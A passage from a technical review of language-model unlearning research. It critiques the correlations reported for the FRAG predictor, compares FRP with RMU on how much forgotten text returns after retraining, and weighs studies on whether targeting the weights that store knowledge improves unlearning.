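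The reported correlations for FRAG don't match the scores listed for each run. Over the 24 runs without FRP, the listed distances give a correlation of −0.10, as reported, but the listed FRAG scores give about −0.30 instead of −0.74. For all 15 runs on the smaller model, the FRAG scores give about −0.63 instead of the reported −0.92. Rounding is too small to explain either gap.

FRAG also hardly distinguishes between dense methods, which change nearly all the weights a little, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Across the 18 runs with gradient difference, NPO and RMU, the listed scores correlate with recovery at about 0.1. NPO had the least recovery of the three methods for both models and all three forget set sizes, but its FRAG score was always lowest or tied for lowest, which should predict the most recovery. The overall correlation therefore comes mainly from the difference between pruning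 and dense training.

Comparing FRP with RMU at nearly equal general usefulness gives better evidence that the choice of weights matters. When each method removed 20 of TOFU's authors, the share of forgotten text that could be extracted rose by 0.16 after FRP and 0.30 after RMU. FRP's advantage was larger with smaller forget sets. FRP slowed recovery but didn't prevent it, and ten rounds of retraining raised the extractable share from 0.06 to 0.75.

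Chen and colleagues also replaced FRAG's activations with measures based on gradients or curvature. On the smaller model, the two best replacements had correlations of −0.84 and −0.79, and two others had the wrong sign. They conclude that activations work best, but this relies on the reported −0.92 for activations. The comparison also doesn't test weights against geometry, because activation strengths are themselves a simple geometric measure. They measure how strongly forget and retain texts activate each coordinate of the representation, so the ratio between the two is a crude measure of overlap.

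### Does it help to know where knowledge is stored?

Some unlearning methods first look for the weights that store the target knowledge, then change only those. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of finding these weights, using facts from TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. They used each one to pick 10% of the value vectors, which an MLP block adds to the hidden state, and then updated only those vectors with NPO. On both models, choosing the 10% at random gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than any of the three.

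The techniques might simply have picked the wrong weights, so Lee and colleagues created models in which they knew the right ones:

- They trained a model on the retained facts, using all its weights. This model is also the ideal result of unlearning.
- They taught it the forget set by updating only a random 10% of its value vectors.
- They unlearned the forget set by updating either those same vectors or a different random 10%.

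Updating the correct vectors gave no detectable advantage over updating the others. The comparison covered four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the trade-off, and none of the 16 differences came close to statistical significance (all p-values were above 0.3). With NPO on Llama, the area under the curve of retention against forgetting was 0.619 for the correct vectors and 0.625 for the others.

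This can happen because different weights can produce the same output. If a model computes $w_1x+w_2x$ and learning a fact added 1 to $w_1$, subtracting 1 from $w_2$ restores the original output. When Lee and colleagues trained the blocks' outputs to match those of the ideal model, the wrong vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the right ones.

An experiment on image classifiers had a similar result. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) removed whole classes with SalUn, which updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. The removed class was equally recoverable from the representations when they instead updated a random selection of the same size, or every weight. Before any selection, about 92% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 was in the last layers,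 so all three versions mostly changed the same part of the network.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) present evidence that it does matter which weights unlearning changes. They continued the pretraining of two OLMo models on the personal details of invented people, restricting the updates from each group's details to an assigned 5% of the eligible weights. They then measured how well the changes made by unlearning picked out the weights that stored the forgotten details, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the main test, in which the smaller model had to forget email addresses, none of the three existing methods scored above 0.515. Gradient difference restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915. It also made the model forget slightly better than SimNPO, the best existing method, and led to the fewest leaked addresses after further training on other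 people's details. For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO was equally resistant to leaks after such training.

The two studies measured different outcomes. Lee and colleagues compared forgetting with retention and did no relearning test, while the clearest benefit in LACUNA was that less knowledge returned. Location could therefore affect how long unlearning lasts without improving the initial trade-off. But only Lee and colleagues changed location alone. In LACUNA, the version given the correct weights also used a different loss from the methods it was compared with, and Boglioni and colleagues don't report testing gradient difference on an equal number of random weights. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) also found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the robustness of unlearning depended strongly on how they chose the components to edit.

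### Comparisons on the same forget sets

No published study seems to compare CUD, unlearning gradient sensitivity or FRAG with variance, effective rank or overlap on the same forget sets, so nobody can yet rank them against geometry. Comparing their published correlations wouldn't settle the ranking, because the correlations concern different outcomes.

Narrower comparisons of gradients with geometry have had mixed results. Patil and colleagues got better results with variance than with gradients, but they scored the two against different measures of damage. *PrivUn* got better results with gradients, and *Loss is Not Behavior* found little difference between gradient size and overlap as predictors.

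Su and colleagues excluded gradients from their forecast, but they tested how much of its accuracy came from geometry. On Llama, they compared regressions using only the relation between the centres of the two sets with regressions using all 80 features. With all the features, the rank correlation with actual damage rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for gradient ascent and from 0.35 to 0.56 for NPO, but changed little for UNDIAL, from 0.60 to 0.59. Distance between topics therefore accounted for much of the forecast's accuracy, and other features, such as text length and spread, helped with two of the three methods. Su and colleagues report a much higher correlation for gradient ascent elsewhere, 0.93, and don't explain the difference.

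The easy and hard sets from Cheng and colleagues would allow a direct comparison with little compute. Running both sets through the original model would show whether the hard examples have higher variance or lie closer to the retained authors. If they do, a developer might be able to identify them without extracting circuits or running trial unlearning.
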